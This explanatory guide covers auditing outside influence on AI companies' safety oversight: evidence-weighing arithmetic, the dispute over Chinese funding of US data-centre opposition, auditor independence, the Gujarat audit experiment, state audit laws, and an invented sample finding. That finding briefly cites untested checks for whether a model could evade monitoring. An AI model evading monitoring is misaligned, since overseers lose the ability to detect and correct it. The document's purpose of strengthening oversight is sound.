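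The auditor can test for this by picking ten decisions and comparing the register's timestamps with emails and calendar entries from the same week. If the register lists 60 decisions and no objections, the auditor should also talk to the people who might have objected before concluding that everyone agreed.

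## Weighing the evidence and avoiding false accusations

An auditor may find a cluster of similar accounts, a critic who won't name her donors and a safety committee that changed its mind. Each could have an innocent cause, and so could all three together. Before anyone names a sponsor, the auditor has to work out how strongly the evidence favours one explanation over the others.

The best public example of weighing evidence badly is the 2026 dispute over whether China finances American opposition to data centres. The dispute concerns AI companies' infrastructure, not their internal oversight, but an auditor could easily repeat the accusers' mistakes.

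### Four explanations for a hostile campaign

Suppose several hundred accounts and two small groups attack a laboratory's outside evaluator in the same month. They may be genuine opponents, or a commercial rival may be campaigning in its own name. Some may be content farms, which post whatever attracts views and advertising money. Or a covert sponsor, possibly also a rival, may be paying for the attacks.

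| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine opposition | Critics have a history with the subject, appear in person and disagree with one another | Invented identities, or critics who stop when a payment does |
| Open commercial rivalry | The rival makes the same argument to customers and regulators | The critics' demands would hurt the rival too |
| Content farm | The same accounts post on many popular subjects | They keep posting on a subject that attracts few views |
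| Covert sponsor | Somebody hides payments, instructions or shared drafts | Full accounts and contracts that show other sources of money |

Evidence helps an auditor choose between explanations only if it is more likely under some than under others. Angry posts after a bad test result are expected under all four, so they don't help. Behavior after the public loses interest is more useful, because a content farm should move on, while a covert sponsor who wants to influence a vote in three weeks should keep paying. More than one explanation can also be true at once, as when a content farm copies genuine critics and a sponsor promotes both.

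A foreign location is especially easy to misread. In Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim*, pro-AI groups cited "Indiana Life", a Facebook page run from Bangladesh, as part of a China-driven effort, though they admitted they couldn't quantify that effort. But in WIRED's *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers*, an analyst at Graphika, a company that studies social media, said such pages may exist only to make money. Because the location fits both explanations, Facebook's payment records and a list of the other pages run by the same people would be more useful evidence.

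### How much two warning signs prove

Suppose an auditor screens 1,000 hostile campaigns, 20 of which have covert sponsors. The screen catches 80 per cent of the sponsored campaigns and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest. It therefore flags 16 sponsored campaigns and 98 unsponsored ones, so a flagged campaign has about a 14 per cent chance of being sponsored.

The auditor then looks for a second sign, such as a website registered just before the campaign began. Suppose this sign appears in half of sponsored campaigns and 5 per cent of the others, which makes it ten times as likely in a sponsored campaign. If the two signs are independent, the second will appear in 8 of the 16 sponsored campaigns and about 5 of the 98 unsponsored ones. A campaign with both signs therefore has about a 62 per cent chance of being sponsored.

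Independence means that among unsponsored campaigns, and likewise among sponsored ones, having one sign doesn't make the other more likely. That would be a poor assumption if the screen had looked for newly created accounts, because an honest group that forms in response to a new model will often open its accounts and register its website in the same week, and so show both signs.

The second sign appears in 49 of the 980 unsponsored campaigns. If half of those 49 were among the 98 that the screen had already flagged, a campaign with both signs would have only about a 25 per cent chance of being sponsored. If all 49 were among them, the chance would be 14 per cent, the same as before the auditor looked for the second sign. An auditor should ask what innocent event could produce both signs before multiplying the figures for the two signs together.

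The result also depends heavily on how common covert sponsorship is:

| Share of campaigns with a covert sponsor | Chance after the screen | Chance after a second, independent sign |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1.6% | 14% |
| 2% | 14% | 62% |
| 10% | 47% | 90% |

The true share of sponsored campaigns is unknown, so a report can't use this arithmetic to state the probability that a particular campaign is sponsored. But the arithmetic shows how strong the evidence must be. If sponsorship is as rare as in the first row, a campaign with two good signs of it is still much more likely to be innocent than sponsored.

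### Confidence, and three claims about who did it

Likelihood is how probable a conclusion is, while confidence describes how good the evidence for it is. American intelligence agencies rate the two separately, and use "likely" for a probability of about 55 to 80 per cent. The 62 per cent above would count as likely, but it would deserve low confidence because it rests on invented rates. An auditor could define three levels of confidence:

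- **High:** independent sources agree, at least one of them is first-hand, and the auditor has tested the other explanations.
- **Moderate:** the evidence is credible, but one other explanation remains plausible or nobody else can check the main source.
- **Low:** the evidence is thin, second-hand or from one source with an interest in the answer.

Attribution needs separate ratings for the country an operation came from, the contractor that ran it and the client that commissioned it. OpenAI thought a private Chinese firm with provincial government clients probably ran the "Data Center Bandwagon" accounts. But such a firm may also have other clients, or may post on its own initiative to demonstrate its services. Even if a province ordered the posts, that wouldn't show that the central government knew about them.

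Attribution becomes less certain with each step from country to contractor to client. Suppose an auditor is 95 per cent sure of the country, 80 per cent sure of the contractor if the country is right, and 50 per cent sure of the client if the contractor is right. The chance that all three are right is 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 38 per cent. The auditor could confidently name the country but should not name the client.

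Others tend to drop these distinctions when they repeat a finding. For example, *OpenAI says China launched influence campaign to shape US attitudes* (Nickel, Khorram and Wendler, 2026) refers to "China-backed operatives", which implies a state sponsor that OpenAI had not identified.

### The claim that China finances data-centre opposition

In May 2026 the US interior secretary, Doug Burgum, told an industry event that opposition to data centres was not "organic and local" and that some of it was "foreign-sourced dark money", according to Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm*, an NPR report. When he made a similar claim on television, he offered no concrete evidence (Fortune, 2026). The fund manager Gavin Baker said on the podcast *All-In* that there might be a campaign funded by the Chinese Communist Party. NPR notes that many of the wealthy people who promote the theory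 have money in AI.

The fullest written case is the Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026), published on 18 May. It describes three streams of foreign influence:

| Stream | What the institute documents | What it doesn't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese and Russian state media | Stories against American data centres under the outlets' own names | That the stories changed anyone's mind |
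| Groups funded by Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman in Shanghai | About $278 million to six non-profits between 2017 and 2023, and articles against data centres and chip export controls | That China directed the groups, or how much money went to opposing data centres |
| Foreign philanthropists and foundations | More than $2 billion to American advocacy groups | That the money came from China, or how much went to opposing data centres |

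The institute leaves open whether the three streams coordinate with one another. It also overstates an important piece of evidence when it concludes that payments to a related network in India were "judicially identified" as Chinese government money. The source it cites is a police charge sheet, which is an accusation, not a court's finding. The institute campaigns for more American computing power, and the report's author, Sam Lyman, used to work for a company that builds AI infrastructure. Both facts are reasons to check his figures, though neither makes them wrong.

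### The case for Chinese involvement

The Singham groups are the most serious part of the institute's evidence. A 2023 New York Times investigation found that they share staff and office space and produce material that closely follows Chinese government positions. In January 2026, CodePink, an anti-war group co-founded by Singham's wife, Jodie Evans, published an article opposing two of Meta's data centres.

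The institute's second report, from June, is about the Party for Socialism and Liberation, a small party whose leadership overlaps heavily with that of Singham's non-profits. In *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, Masley reviews the report's evidence on 21 local campaigns in 14 states and finds one clear success, in Prince George's County, Maryland. The party's chapter there trained residents to canvass, collected 20,000 signatures and brought large crowds to meetings, and the county executive paused permits for data centres.

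Chinese operators have also posted covertly about data centres. OpenAI found some of their accounts. According to Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026), X said in August that about 200 accounts in a suspected Chinese network had also posted on the subject. China has an obvious interest in slowing a competitor, and secret payments to influencers could escape researchers who study only public posts. Darren Linvill, who helps lead a Clemson University research group on foreign influence campaigns, told NPR that he couldn't rule out such payments.

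### The case against it

Linvill also said, "We haven't found much." He thinks Chinese networks post little about American data centres and focus far more on China's image. X's figures fit that view, since the 200 accounts that posted about data centres were only one in a thousand of a network of about 200,000. X did not say how many people saw the posts, and its owner, Elon Musk, needs data centres for his own AI business.

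American opposition to AI data centers is also far too widespread for the known foreign activity to explain. In Gallup's March 2026 survey, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, 71 per cent of Americans opposed building one near them, 48 per cent strongly. Those opposed included 63 per cent of Republicans and 75 per cent of Democrats (Gallup, 2026). The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found lower opposition, but it rose from 49 per cent in the spring to 61 per cent in the summer.

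Polls can't show who pays a particular campaign group, and rapid growth in the number of groups doesn't prove that a sponsor is paying them. *Data center hate is snowballing* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 in the first three months of 2026. Developers were also moving into rural areas that had never dealt with a large data centre, which would produce new local groups without any sponsor.

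Masley disputes the institute's use of its figures. European donors gave the $2 billion to hundreds of American groups, mostly over about ten years, and some of those groups later opposed data centres. The institute also emphasises a December 2025 letter demanding a national moratorium, which came 107 days before Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to impose one. Masley found credible ties to Singham's network for only two of the letter's 231 signatories. He adds that the bill would ban exports of advanced computing hardware to countries without equivalent AI safeguards, including China, which would be an unlikely provision in a bill written to suit Beijing. Masley thinks much of the opposition to data centres is mistaken, so he has no obvious reason to defend it.

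The party's success in Maryland doesn't settle who funds it either. Masley notes that the party was founded in 2004, long before Singham began funding his network, and that the institute doesn't show that Singham funds the party. The party also campaigned under its own name. On the public evidence, its campaign was open pressure that drew on opposition most Americans already shared.

Overall, the evidence supports the limited claim that Chinese operators and some groups sympathetic to Beijing joined an existing movement, but not the claim that China finances it. The denial in *Americans' Opposition to Data Centers Has Nothing to Do with China* (2026), from the Chinese state-run newspaper Science and Technology Daily, isn't evidence either way, because Beijing would deny the claim whether or not it was true.

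### Several claims that relied on one report

Several politicians and investors made the accusation, so the evidence seemed to be growing, but much of it came from one report by the Bitcoin Policy Institute. Republican leaders of a House committee relied heavily on the institute when they asked the FBI for a briefing. Senator Tom Cotton repeated its $2 billion figure in a letter alleging a network "led by the Chinese Communist Party". Kevin O'Leary, an investor in a planned Utah data centre, used one of its graphics in a video. Counting these as three independent signs would repeat the mistake in the website example.

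The claim also grew as others repeated it. WDEZ, a Wisconsin radio station, told its audience that the institute's second report had uncovered "foreign governments and companies" influencing voters, although that report was about an American political party. An auditor should trace every claim back to whoever first saw the evidence, and count other sources only if they checked the evidence themselves.

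### The accusation against two Utah organisations

O'Leary went further than most and named people. On 11 May, a week before the institute published its first report, he said on Fox News that opponents of his project had ties to the Chinese government. He named Alliance for a Better Utah, a progressive non-profit, Elevate Strategies, a political consultancy, and three people connected with them. His evidence had four parts, and none of them could support the accusation:

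- **Motive.** CP24's *Kevin O’Leary accuses data centre opponents of being funded by China* (2026) quotes him asking which adversary would want to stop America building its grid, and answering: "There's only one. It's China." That reasoning would convict every opponent of every data centre.
- **Internet addresses.** He said his staff had traced misinformation to "two cells inside of Utah". Outsiders can't normally see the internet addresses behind social media accounts, and a Utah address is what an honest Utah group would have.
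- **A tax return.** He called the non-profit's Form 990 "irrefutable", according to FOX 13. But the published version of that form usually leaves out the donors' names.
- **An intermediary.** He alleged "Chinese linked funding channels" through an organisation called Arabella, as The Salt Lake Tribune (2026) reported. Arabella is an American firm that has managed a network of advocacy funds. The foreign donor that the Bitcoin Policy Institute traces to that network is Swiss.

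According to the group's communications director, O'Leary had claimed that the Communist Party was sending the group millions of dollars. NPR checked the group's tax documents and found revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, in line with the past decade. Millions of dollars would have stood out in its accounts, so the check seriously weakens the evidence he offered. It can't rule out a payment in 2026, when the fight over the data centre took place, because the 2024 return wouldn't show it. Only the group's current accounts could, and nobody has given a reason to suspect them.

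On 25 June O'Leary wrote that he had "no evidence" that China funded any of the organisations or people he had named. Their lawyers said he did so only after receiving a legal demand (Fortune, 2026). Fox News apologised the next day, and a state senator who had shared the claim apologised too. O'Leary still maintained that China was spreading misinformation about data centres across the country, which is a different claim and easier to defend.

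The non-profit, its founder Josh Kanter and Gabrielle Finlayson of Elevate Strategies sued O'Leary and Fox News for defamation in July. In September the defendants asked the court to dismiss the case. They argued that the statements were protected speech, according to *Kevin O'Leary argues no 'reasonable viewer' took his Chinese influence claims as fact* (Banta, 2026). The senator's apology is hard to reconcile with that defence, since it shows that at least one viewer, a public official, had believed O'Leary.

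The third person, Taylor Knuth, also sued. According to KSL's *Another Utahn sues Kevin O'Leary, Fox News over defamation claims*, he had left the non-profit on 2 April, more than five weeks before the interview, and his part in the dispute was limited to a few social media posts and private conversations. A phone call to the non-profit would have established that he no longer worked there. He was looking for work and says that his job leads disappeared, a claim the court hasn't tested.

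### How exposing an operation can hurt real critics

Roth (2026) argues in *Will reports of foreign influence campaigns be used to discredit valid criticisms* that officials and companies could use even accurate reports of foreign operations to dismiss critics of AI as foreign pawns, and that critics may censor themselves to avoid the label. The Utah case supports the first claim. The second is less certain, since staff at Alliance for a Better Utah laughed at the accusation and made a fundraising video about it. However, an established group can dismiss such an accusation more easily than a man looking for a job.

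Even carefully worded findings can lead to broader accusations. OpenAI acknowledged that the data-centre debate was genuine, but Nickel and colleagues still expected its findings to encourage wider claims of foreign meddling. Cotton asked for his investigation the day OpenAI published the findings.

Keeping quiet about real operations would be worse, because the operators could continue and genuine critics wouldn't know that false accounts had joined them. The auditor can reduce the harm by stating the main finding and its limit in the same sentence, so that anyone who quotes the sentence includes both. "Forty false accounts copied the critics' arguments, and we found no link to the critics" is harder to misuse than "Covert network attacks safety committee" with a qualification later in the report.

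Auditors have to apply the same standard to the company's supporters as to its critics. Capelouto (2026), in *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash*, cites a WIRED report that a group backed by technology figures paid influencers to portray China as a technological threat. Whether that was an influence operation depends on whether the influencers hid the payments, as it would for critics.

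### Reporting three separate findings

An auditor may find that an operation existed, that it reached its audience, or that it changed a decision. Each finding needs its own evidence and its own level of confidence. The data-centre cases come out very differently:

| Case | Did an operation exist? | Did it reach its audience? | Did it change a decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts that OpenAI found | Very likely, with moderate confidence because only OpenAI has seen the logs | Hardly at all | No evidence |
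| The 200 accounts that X found | Likely, with low confidence because X published few details | Unknown | No evidence |
| The party's campaign in Maryland | No evidence of a hidden sponsor | Yes, but as an open campaign | It probably contributed to the pause in permits |
| The two Utah organisations | No evidence | No operation to assess | No operation to assess |

A single verdict of "foreign influence" would hide the difference between the Maryland campaign and the accounts that OpenAI found. The Maryland campaign probably influenced a decision, but no one has shown that it was a covert operation. The accounts were covert but achieved almost nothing.

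"No evidence" also needs explaining, because it can mean that the auditor looked in the right place and found nothing, or that nobody let the auditor look. In the invented case of the forty fake customers, suppose that one agency ran the accounts, a briefing to the safety committee quoted three of them, and a draft from before their first post already proposed the shorter tests. The auditor could report:

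1. An operation existed. High confidence, based on the agency's contract and the platform's records.
2. It reached the committee. High confidence, based on the briefing and two members' recollections.
3. It probably did not change the decision. Moderate confidence, because the draft came first but one member refused to be interviewed.

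## Keeping the audit independent and acting on its findings

Outsiders who might influence an AI company's safety committee could also try to influence its auditor, and so could the company's own managers. Before anyone has a particular case in mind, the company should therefore decide who will do the audit, who will pay for it and who will receive the findings.

### Who could do the work

| Auditor | Access | Independence | Who could lean on it |
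|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | The company's files, staff and systems | Reports to the board, but the company employs it | Senior managers, through pay, budgets and promotion |
| Outside firm | Whatever its contract allows | Outside the company's hierarchy, but wants its contract renewed | The company and the firm's other clients |
| Embedded evaluators | Roughly what an employee sees | Depends on who pays them and who can dismiss them | The company, their funders and the colleagues they work beside |
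| Government body | Whatever the law lets it demand | The company can't dismiss it | Ministers, legislators and lobbyists |

Internal auditors know where the company keeps its records and can watch for changes all year. But their careers depend on the company, and Schuett cites research on how hard internal auditors find it to stay independent of senior management.

An outside firm may have more to lose by upsetting another client than by upsetting the AI company. If it earns $2 million a year from a laboratory and $60 million from the laboratory's cloud supplier, it has a strong reason not to look closely at the supplier. The usual cautionary example is Enron, an energy company whose outside auditors failed to report its fraud. Anderljung and colleagues blame the auditors' lack of independence and their formulaic standards, but also an oversight committee that lacked expertise and resources.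 Independent directors who commission an audit of outside influence could also lack expertise if none of them has ever run an investigation.

Evaluators embedded in the laboratory may notice things that a visiting auditor would miss. To trace a governance decision, though, they would need more access than an ordinary employee, who can't read board minutes or investors' side letters.

A government body may be able to compel outsiders to hand over evidence, which none of the others can do. But it can't credibly investigate pressure from its own government, such as the Department of War's demands on Anthropic. It may also hesitate to use its powers. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the Swiss financial supervisor FINMA, which worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023.

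A combination would probably work best. The independent directors could hire an outside firm, internal audit could supply the routine records, and a second outside team could repeat some of the checks. Regulators would handle evidence that only they can obtain, such as brokers' records.

### Why management should not set the mandate

Suppose a chief executive wants to release a model in June. An investor secretly pays an adviser who recommends the June release, and a rival secretly funds a campaigner who opposes it. Both are influence operations, but an auditor who answers to the chief executive will probably hear only about the campaigner. Management could exclude the adviser without explicitly telling the auditor to, by limiting the mandate to "hostile campaigns", which wouldn't cover pressure that management welcomed.

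Such a mandate would also encourage the auditor to treat critics as hostile agents. OpenAI had a fair question about a competitor's money when it subpoenaed small non-profits, but it demanded far more than it needed to answer that question. An internal audit with the same bias would be harder to challenge, because its targets might never learn about it.

The audit contract can prevent much of this with four terms:

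1. The independent directors choose the auditor and set the fee. Only they can end the contract early, and they must give a written reason.
2. The mandate covers pressure to loosen oversight as well as pressure to tighten it, whether or not management agrees with the aim.
3. The auditor can see any document about a decision on the exposure map, and reports every refusal to the directors.
4. The directors receive the findings before management does.

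The directors can check for bias by counting how many cases the auditor opens on each group. If 14 of 15 cases concern critics and only one concerns an investor, supplier or customer, the directors should ask how the auditor chose the cases, though there may be a good reason for the imbalance.

A finding may also concern one of the independent directors. At Anthropic, the auditor could then report to the trust. At OpenAI, the auditor would need to find someone who sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's.

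### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to keep auditors honest comes from audits of factory pollution. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants likely to pollute heavily to hire a certified auditor every year. Plants paid only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements. This happened even though no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed a false report could lose its certificate.

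Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system. Their two-year experiment covered 473 plants. By random selection, 240 stayed under the old rules and 233 moved to a system with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, which was enough to cover the work.
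3. Independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat readings earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also had the colleges repeat readings at plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. They could then compare what auditors reported under each system with what the colleges measured:

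| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat readings of airborne particles just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

"Just below" means between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit. Auditors under the old system apparently chose numbers that would satisfy the regulator without looking too good. They reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but in the repeat readings 59 per cent did.

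Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year, and they reported more pollution at the plants under the new system. So the improvement didn't come only from more honest firms joining the experiment.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

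### How far the result carries over

Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other industries. The lesson about incentives probably does apply, because it doesn't depend on anything specific to pollution. An auditor that the client can replace next year has a reason to become known for leniency, even if nobody offers a bribe. Gujarat's safeguards, rotation and certification, did not remove that reason.

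The result may not carry over, for three reasons. First, a pollution reading has a fairly definite right answer that someone else can measure ten days later, but no instrument can measure whether a supplier influenced a vote. Second, Gujarat had dozens of audit firms to assign at random. If only three firms were qualified to audit AI developers, a developer could cultivate good relations with all of them. Third, the plants had reason to fear an honest report, since the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of them in the year before the experiment.

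The experiment tested all four changes together, so nobody knows how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Without repeat readings, for example, a plant could still pay an auditor on the side, and without random assignment, auditors known to be lenient would still win business. An AI company that adopted only the central pool shouldn't expect the same results as in Gujarat.

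A version for AI developers could repeat the parts of the audit that have definite answers, such as whether a director's declaration matches the company registers. Suppose an auditor makes 60 such checks and fakes six. A second team that repeated 12 of the 60, chosen at random, would have about a 75 per cent chance of catching at least one fake. The directors could also plant a test case, such as an undeclared payment from an invented company to an invented consultant, and see whether the auditor reported it. They would have to record the test in advance with someone outside the company, so that nobody later mistook it for real evidence.

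Auditors' pay needs more care here than in Gujarat, where nearly all the pressure was to report too little, because an auditor of outside influence can also report too much. Anderljung and colleagues suggest rewarding outside teams that expose flaws in a model, which makes sense when anyone can reproduce the flaw. But a bonus for each influence operation reported would reward false accusations. Any bonus should depend on how well the auditor's factual checks agree with the second team's.

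### What current rules and promises require

By December 2026, several American laws and promises dealt with audits of AI developers, but none yet required a developer to have its safety framework audited, and none was designed to detect outside influence.

| Arrangement | State in December 2026 | Who chooses the auditor | Coverage of outside influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed in July; annual audits start in 2028 | The developer | Indirect, through internal controls |
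| California SB 813 | Signed in September; takes effect on 1 January 2027 | The developer, if it wants an audit | None evident |
| California AB 1405 | Signed in September; registration of auditors due by 2029 | The developer, if it wants an audit | The auditor's own conflicts of interest |
| White House accord | Signed in September; not legally binding | Each company | Not among its four published layers |
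| Embedded evaluators | Promised by Anthropic and OpenAI in September | Not settled in public | None announced |

Illinois has gone furthest. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the state's audit requirement covers developers of the largest models with annual revenue above $500 million. The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The audit report must describe any material departure from the rules and assess whether the senior staff in charge of safety have real authority.

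That last requirement could expose some outside influence. If a safety officer refused a release and a sales director overruled her after a customer's call, the auditor might report that she lacked authority. But under the list of required contents, the auditor doesn't have to find out who called. The scope may be narrower still, since DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) interprets the audit as covering only the law's section on safety frameworks.

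The Illinois system also shares the main weakness of Gujarat's old system, because the developer hires and pays its own auditor. The ban on payment by results helps, but an auditor may still be lenient in the hope of getting next year's contract. The developer decides what to remove from the report before sending it to the state. It has to keep the full version, but DLA Piper found no provision that gives a state body an explicit right to see it. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the law also exempts some of the information from public-records requests.

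The penalties are light for companies of this size. A repeat violation can cost up to $3 million, about what Anthropic took in every 25 minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

California's new AI laws regulate auditors but do not require developers to use them. The title of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* could suggest otherwise. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that neither law makes an audit a condition of doing business in the state, although having one may reduce a company's legal liability. SB 813 lets the state recognise "independent verification organisations" that assess AI systems, and a California State Senate announcement describes the scheme as voluntary.

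AB 1405's conflict-of-interest rule suits audits of outside influence better than the Illinois ban on financial ties between auditor and developer. It bars an auditor with any financial, business, employment or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair objectivity. That should include a stake in the developer's competitor, which the Illinois ban does not appear to cover. AB 1405 also bars auditors from reviewing their own earlier work, and bars the developer's former employees, for 12 months, from auditing anything they were responsible for. However, it applies to audits of controls needed to comply with state law, so it might not cover a separate investigation of outside influence.

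On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered the state to bring forward some of the two laws' deadlines by about a year. His order also raises the possibility of placing verification organisations inside frontier AI companies.

Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* says, in discussing the executives' September meeting with President Trump, that the federal government has preferred self-regulation. A company could use the outside auditor and board committee in the executives' accord to examine outside influence, but the accord doesn't call for this.

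The embedded-evaluator promises are also incomplete. Anthropic compares its plan to bank supervision, but Rosenbacke and colleagues point out three differences. A bank doesn't pay its supervisor voluntarily, the supervisor can escalate from a question to a warning to an order, and it can ultimately stop the bank from doing something. In October, they could find no laboratory that had said who outside the company could stop its activities.

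### What the proposals would add

Rosenbacke and colleagues want the laboratories to pay into a common fund run by an independent body, much like Gujarat's central pool. The supervisors would have employee-level access, and the laboratory could not dismiss them. They would take a concern first to a named senior person, then to the board, and then to the independent body, with a time limit at each stage. They could also halt any action on a short list, such as releasing a model above a certain capability level.

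An independent body would reduce each laboratory's control over its supervisors, but outsiders would have a reason to influence that body. A supplier that could choose one of the body's members might gain influence over every laboratory at once. The body would need its own exposure map, and its members would have to declare their interests.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, instead proposes a market in which the government would authorise several private bodies to certify developers. Developers that opted in would gain protection from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Competition might produce better methods than a single regulator would, but it could also let developers shop for the most lenient body, as plants did in Gujarat. Ball recognises the danger of a "race to the bottom" and includes safeguards, but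 the incentive would remain as long as developers chose their own certifier.

A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would have the government license and oversee organisations of this kind, and Virginia has ordered a study of the idea. Both concern model safety. A law that also covered outside influence would have to give auditors access to contracts, board minutes and declarations of interest, which they would not need just to test a model.

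### From finding to response

An auditor who finds an influence operation may feel pressure to announce it at once, especially if it embarrasses a rival. A fixed order of steps makes it less likely that someone will destroy evidence or accuse the wrong person:

1. **Preserve the evidence.** Before contacting anyone involved, the auditor copies the original files, suspends automatic deletion and records who handled each item. Posts need saving early because they may vanish when a platform removes the accounts.
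2. **Tell the independent directors.** They should hear within a day or so if a decision is imminent. Anyone whose conduct or interests feature in the finding stays out of the discussion.
3. **Decide whom else to inform.** False accounts are a matter for the platform. Threats, bribes, suspected market manipulation and recruitment by a foreign state are matters for the authorities, after legal advice.
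4. **Let those named reply.** They receive the specific claims and enough of the evidence to answer them, with perhaps ten working days to do so.
5. **Publish with stated confidence.** The report rates each conclusion separately and includes the replies.
6. **Re-examine any affected decision.** People without a conflict decide again, using the original evidence and leaving out whatever the operation supplied.

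The third step may have to come before the fourth, because a warning could help a criminal hide evidence. If the company is about to release a model, the sixth step can't wait for the others. The directors should consider a short delay as soon as they hear of the finding, because they can't fully undo a release.

Illinois will also require large developers to keep an anonymous channel for safety reports. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says that whoever files a report will receive monthly updates, and officers and directors will receive quarterly summaries. That should make it harder to suppress a complaint, but a quarterly summary is too slow if the complaint concerns a vote next week. The summary also goes to officers, who may be the subject of the complaint.

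Some findings do not deserve publication. If the evidence against a named person is weak, the company can fix the gap in its procedures and publish only what it found about that gap. The directors should record why they withheld the rest, and the auditor should be free to tell them in writing that they are wrong.

### An invented finding in full

The company, people and events in this example are fictional.

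**Finding 3: A supplier secretly paid for advice that the safety committee used**

**Conclusion.** Supplier B, a cloud company waiting to resell Model M, secretly paid an adviser to write a paper in favour of shorter safety tests. On 14 May 2027, the safety committee considered the paper and voted three to two to cut the outside evaluator's testing time from 30 working days to 12. The paper probably contributed to that decision.

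**Evidence.**

- A contract dated 2 March between a public relations agency and the adviser names Supplier B as the client. It sets a fee of $180,000 and forbids the adviser to reveal the client. The adviser gave the auditor a copy.
- The adviser's bank statement shows a first payment of $60,000 from the agency on 9 March.
- Her conflict declaration of 10 April doesn't mention the contract.
- A draft by the company's own testing team, dated 20 February, proposed 20 days because the team had automated some of the work. The figure of 12 days first appears in the adviser's paper of 28 April.
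- The evaluator warned by email on 6 May that 12 days would leave no time for two tests of whether the model could evade monitoring.
- According to the minutes, two of the three members who voted for the cut cited the adviser's paper.

**Rival explanations.** Automation explains why the tests were cut from 30 days to 20, but not from 20 to 12. The adviser had argued for shorter tests in a 2024 article, so she might have given the same advice without payment, though this doesn't explain why the contract hid the client. Competition is the most plausible alternative. A rival released a similar model on 5 May, and the third member who voted for the cut gave that as the reason. The other two may also have considered it.

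The auditor is highly confident that the operation existed and reached the committee, but has low confidence that it changed the decision, because one of the two members who cited the paper declined an interview. The auditor is moderately confident that the decision weakened oversight. Nobody has run the two missing tests, but they might have found nothing.

The auditor doesn't know whether Supplier B asked for the figure of 12 days or whether its senior executives knew about the contract.

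**Replies.** The adviser says she thought the declaration covered only employment. The form's wording, "current employers", supports her account. Supplier B confirms it paid for the research but says it did not know the committee would see it. The agency has not answered two letters.

**Recommended action.**

1. The evaluator should run the two missing tests before the planned release on 21 June. This is necessary even if the payment changed nobody's vote.
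2. The committee should then vote again without the adviser's paper, after its members have read this finding.
3. The independent directors should obtain legal advice by 4 June on whether the payment broke the law or Supplier B's contract with the company.
4. The company should rewrite the declaration form to cover all paid work in the past two years.
5. The public summary should name Supplier B, which has confirmed the payment. It should not name the adviser, because the evidence doesn't show that she meant to deceive the committee.
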